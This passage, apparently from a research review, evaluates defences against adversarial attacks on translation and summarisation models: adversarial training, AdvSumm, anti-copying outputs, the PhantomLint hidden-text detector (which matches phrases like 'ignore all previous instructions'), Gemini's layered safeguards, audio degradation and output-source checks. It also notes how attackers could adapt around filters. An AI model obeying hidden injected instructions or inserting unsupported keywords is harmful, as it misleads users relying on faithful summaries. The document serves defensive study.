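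(1 − *α*) · *L*(*x*, *y*) + *α* · *L*(*x*′, *y*)

where *x* is the original sentence, *x*′ the altered one and *y* the reference translation. With *α* = 1, the model sees only altered sentences. At every training step, the program picks the three most damaging changes in one go, which keeps training less than twice as slow as usual.

The researchers compared training on swapped letters with training on arbitrary word replacements. These are the results for a French-English LSTM:

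| Training | chrF on normal text | Loss in chrF from letter swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 55.67 | 23.60% |
| Word replacements, *α* = 1 | 53.39 | 25.67% |
| Word replacements, *α* = 0.5 | 55.55 | 24.92% |
| Letter swaps, *α* = 1 | 55.60 | 15.72% |
| Letter swaps, *α* = 0.5 | 55.88 | 16.08% |

Training on letter swaps reduced the damage by about a third and hardly affected normal translation. Training on word replacements made the model slightly more vulnerable to letter swaps and, with *α* = 1, worse at translating normal text. If a replacement changes a sentence's meaning, pairing the altered sentence with the old translation trains the model to ignore that change.

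This experiment tested the defence only against the kind of change used in training. The LSTM also had a vocabulary of whole words, so every swapped word was "unknown", and the model may mainly have learned to deal with unknown words. The researchers did not test keyword insertion. A defender training against it would have to exclude altered inputs that contain the keyword's meaning from the training data. Otherwise the model would learn to omit "police" from a summary of a sentence about detectives.

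### Training against changes inside the model

*AdvSumm* avoids the problem of choosing replacement words by altering the encoder's output instead of the text. If *e* is that output, training uses

*e*′ = *e* + *ε* · sign(∂*L*/∂*e*)

The method moves each number in *e* by *ε* in the direction that makes the correct summary less probable, and trains the model to write the correct summary anyway. The researchers designed it to reduce bias. They test it on articles in which people are given names associated with other nationalities, and count how often the summary states a nationality that the article doesn't support.

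For BART, the share of such summaries fell from 5.61% to 1.76%. ROUGE-1 also fell, from 43.45 to 40.02, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that summary quality doesn't suffer. Flan-T5 rarely made this mistake, so its share barely fell (from 0.76% to 0.72%), but it still lost about two points of ROUGE-1.

They also measured political slant by adding up scores for emotive words. Flan-T5's total fell from 3.26 to 0.84, while ROUGE-1 fell from 44.81 to 41.07. With a disturbance ten times stronger, the slant score fell to 0.45, but ROUGE-1 dropped to 14.52, so a low slant score can just mean that the summary is useless.

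In both the nationality errors and keyword attacks, a word in the source can trigger an associated word in the summary that the source doesn't support. *AdvSumm* might therefore help against keyword attacks, but the researchers did not test this. The method also needs a separate encoder, so in its present form it can't work with most current language models.

### Making a system harder to copy

Wallace and colleagues proposed a defence against attackers who train a copy of a commercial translator and use it to build their attacks. The service replaces its best translation with a similar one chosen to push the copy's training in the wrong direction. This lowers the copy's quality, and attacks built on it work less often against the service. The defence also makes translation somewhat worse and slower for honest users.

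Their targeted flips, which force a chosen word into the output, depend on such a copy, so this defence is more relevant to forced words than most other defences are. But it can't stop an attacker who uses a freely available translator as the stand-in or who tries many inputs on the service itself.

### Finding hidden text

Hidden instructions need a different defence. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) presents a tool that compares what a program extracts from a PDF file or web page with what a reader sees.

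1. It extracts the text and looks for passages similar to typical injected instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions".
2. It makes a picture of the part of the page where a suspicious passage should appear.
3. It reads the picture with optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of text back into text.
4. It raises an alarm if suspicious words are in the extracted text but not in the picture.

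This works whether the text is white, tiny, transparent, behind an image or off the page. The tool found the hidden instruction in all 26 artificial test documents and all 113 real ones. It raised no alarm on six documents with visible instructions. Among 3,257 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference, it raised three false alarms (0.09%). Checking a paper took 68 seconds on average on a 2021 laptop, which would be slow for a service that summarises emails while the user waits.

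The tool's perfect score on real documents is weak evidence that it would catch an instruction in unfamiliar wording. It recognises instructions by their similarity to a list of phrases known from hidden instructions, and Murray found most of the documents by searching for such phrases.

The tool would also miss a forged email message like Forcepoint's, which needed neither hidden text nor an instruction. A simpler option would be to give the summariser only the text that OCR can read. This would remove all hidden text and probably turn look-alike characters back into ordinary letters, but it would introduce reading errors into every document. A visible keyword attack would still pass through unchanged.

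### Several safeguards at once

In 2025, Google described safeguards against prompt injection for its Gemini assistant. Classifiers screen emails and files for malicious instructions, and the system adds reminders for the model to keep to the user's task. It also removes suspicious links and asks the user to confirm risky actions.

Layered safeguards can limit the damage when one of them fails. For instance, removing links would help against the false security alerts that Permiso got into Copilot's summaries. But these safeguards are designed to catch instructions and dangerous actions, not a wrong word in an otherwise normal translation.

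### Degrading the sound

The speech translation study comes closest to testing a defence against keyword insertion, though its attacker inserts a whole sentence. The researchers processed the altered recordings before translation to try to destroy the disturbance.

| Processing | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|
| None | 52 of 60 |
| Added noise | 45 of 60 |
| High frequencies removed | 35 of 60 |
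| MP3 compression | 27 of 60 |
| Lower sampling rate | 21 of 60 |
| Reduction to 8 bits | 12 of 60 |

Reducing the audio to 8 bits blocked most attacks but did not restore the correct translation. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the output's similarity to the original rose only from 0.03 to 0.14. The researchers don't report how well Seamless translates normal recordings after the same processing, so it is unclear how much the defence would worsen translations for honest users. The attacker also didn't know about the processing. An attacker who knew could include it in the search, as the researchers did with room echo and background noise for the music played through a loudspeaker.

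### Checking the output against the source

An operator could also check whether the source supports every important word in a summary or translation. In the three "police arrest" examples, this check would catch the two unsupported uses of "arrest" but not the other four keywords, which have near-synonyms in the source.

For translation, a filter using Wu and colleagues' dictionary would miss the 44% of Seq2Sick's successes in which the attack had added a listed translation of the keyword. It would probably also raise many false alarms, because the dictionary lacks many good translations. A language model could judge support more flexibly, but it would be even more likely to accept "detectives" as support for "police".

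In these cases the output is faithful to the altered source, so a defender has to look for the manipulation in the source. Seq2Sick's two-keyword attacks on summarisers more than tripled the perplexity of the input. A filter for improbable text might therefore stop many of them, but it would also stop some harmless texts with typing errors or unusual names. An attacker who knew about the filter could penalise unnatural text in the search, as TWGA already does.
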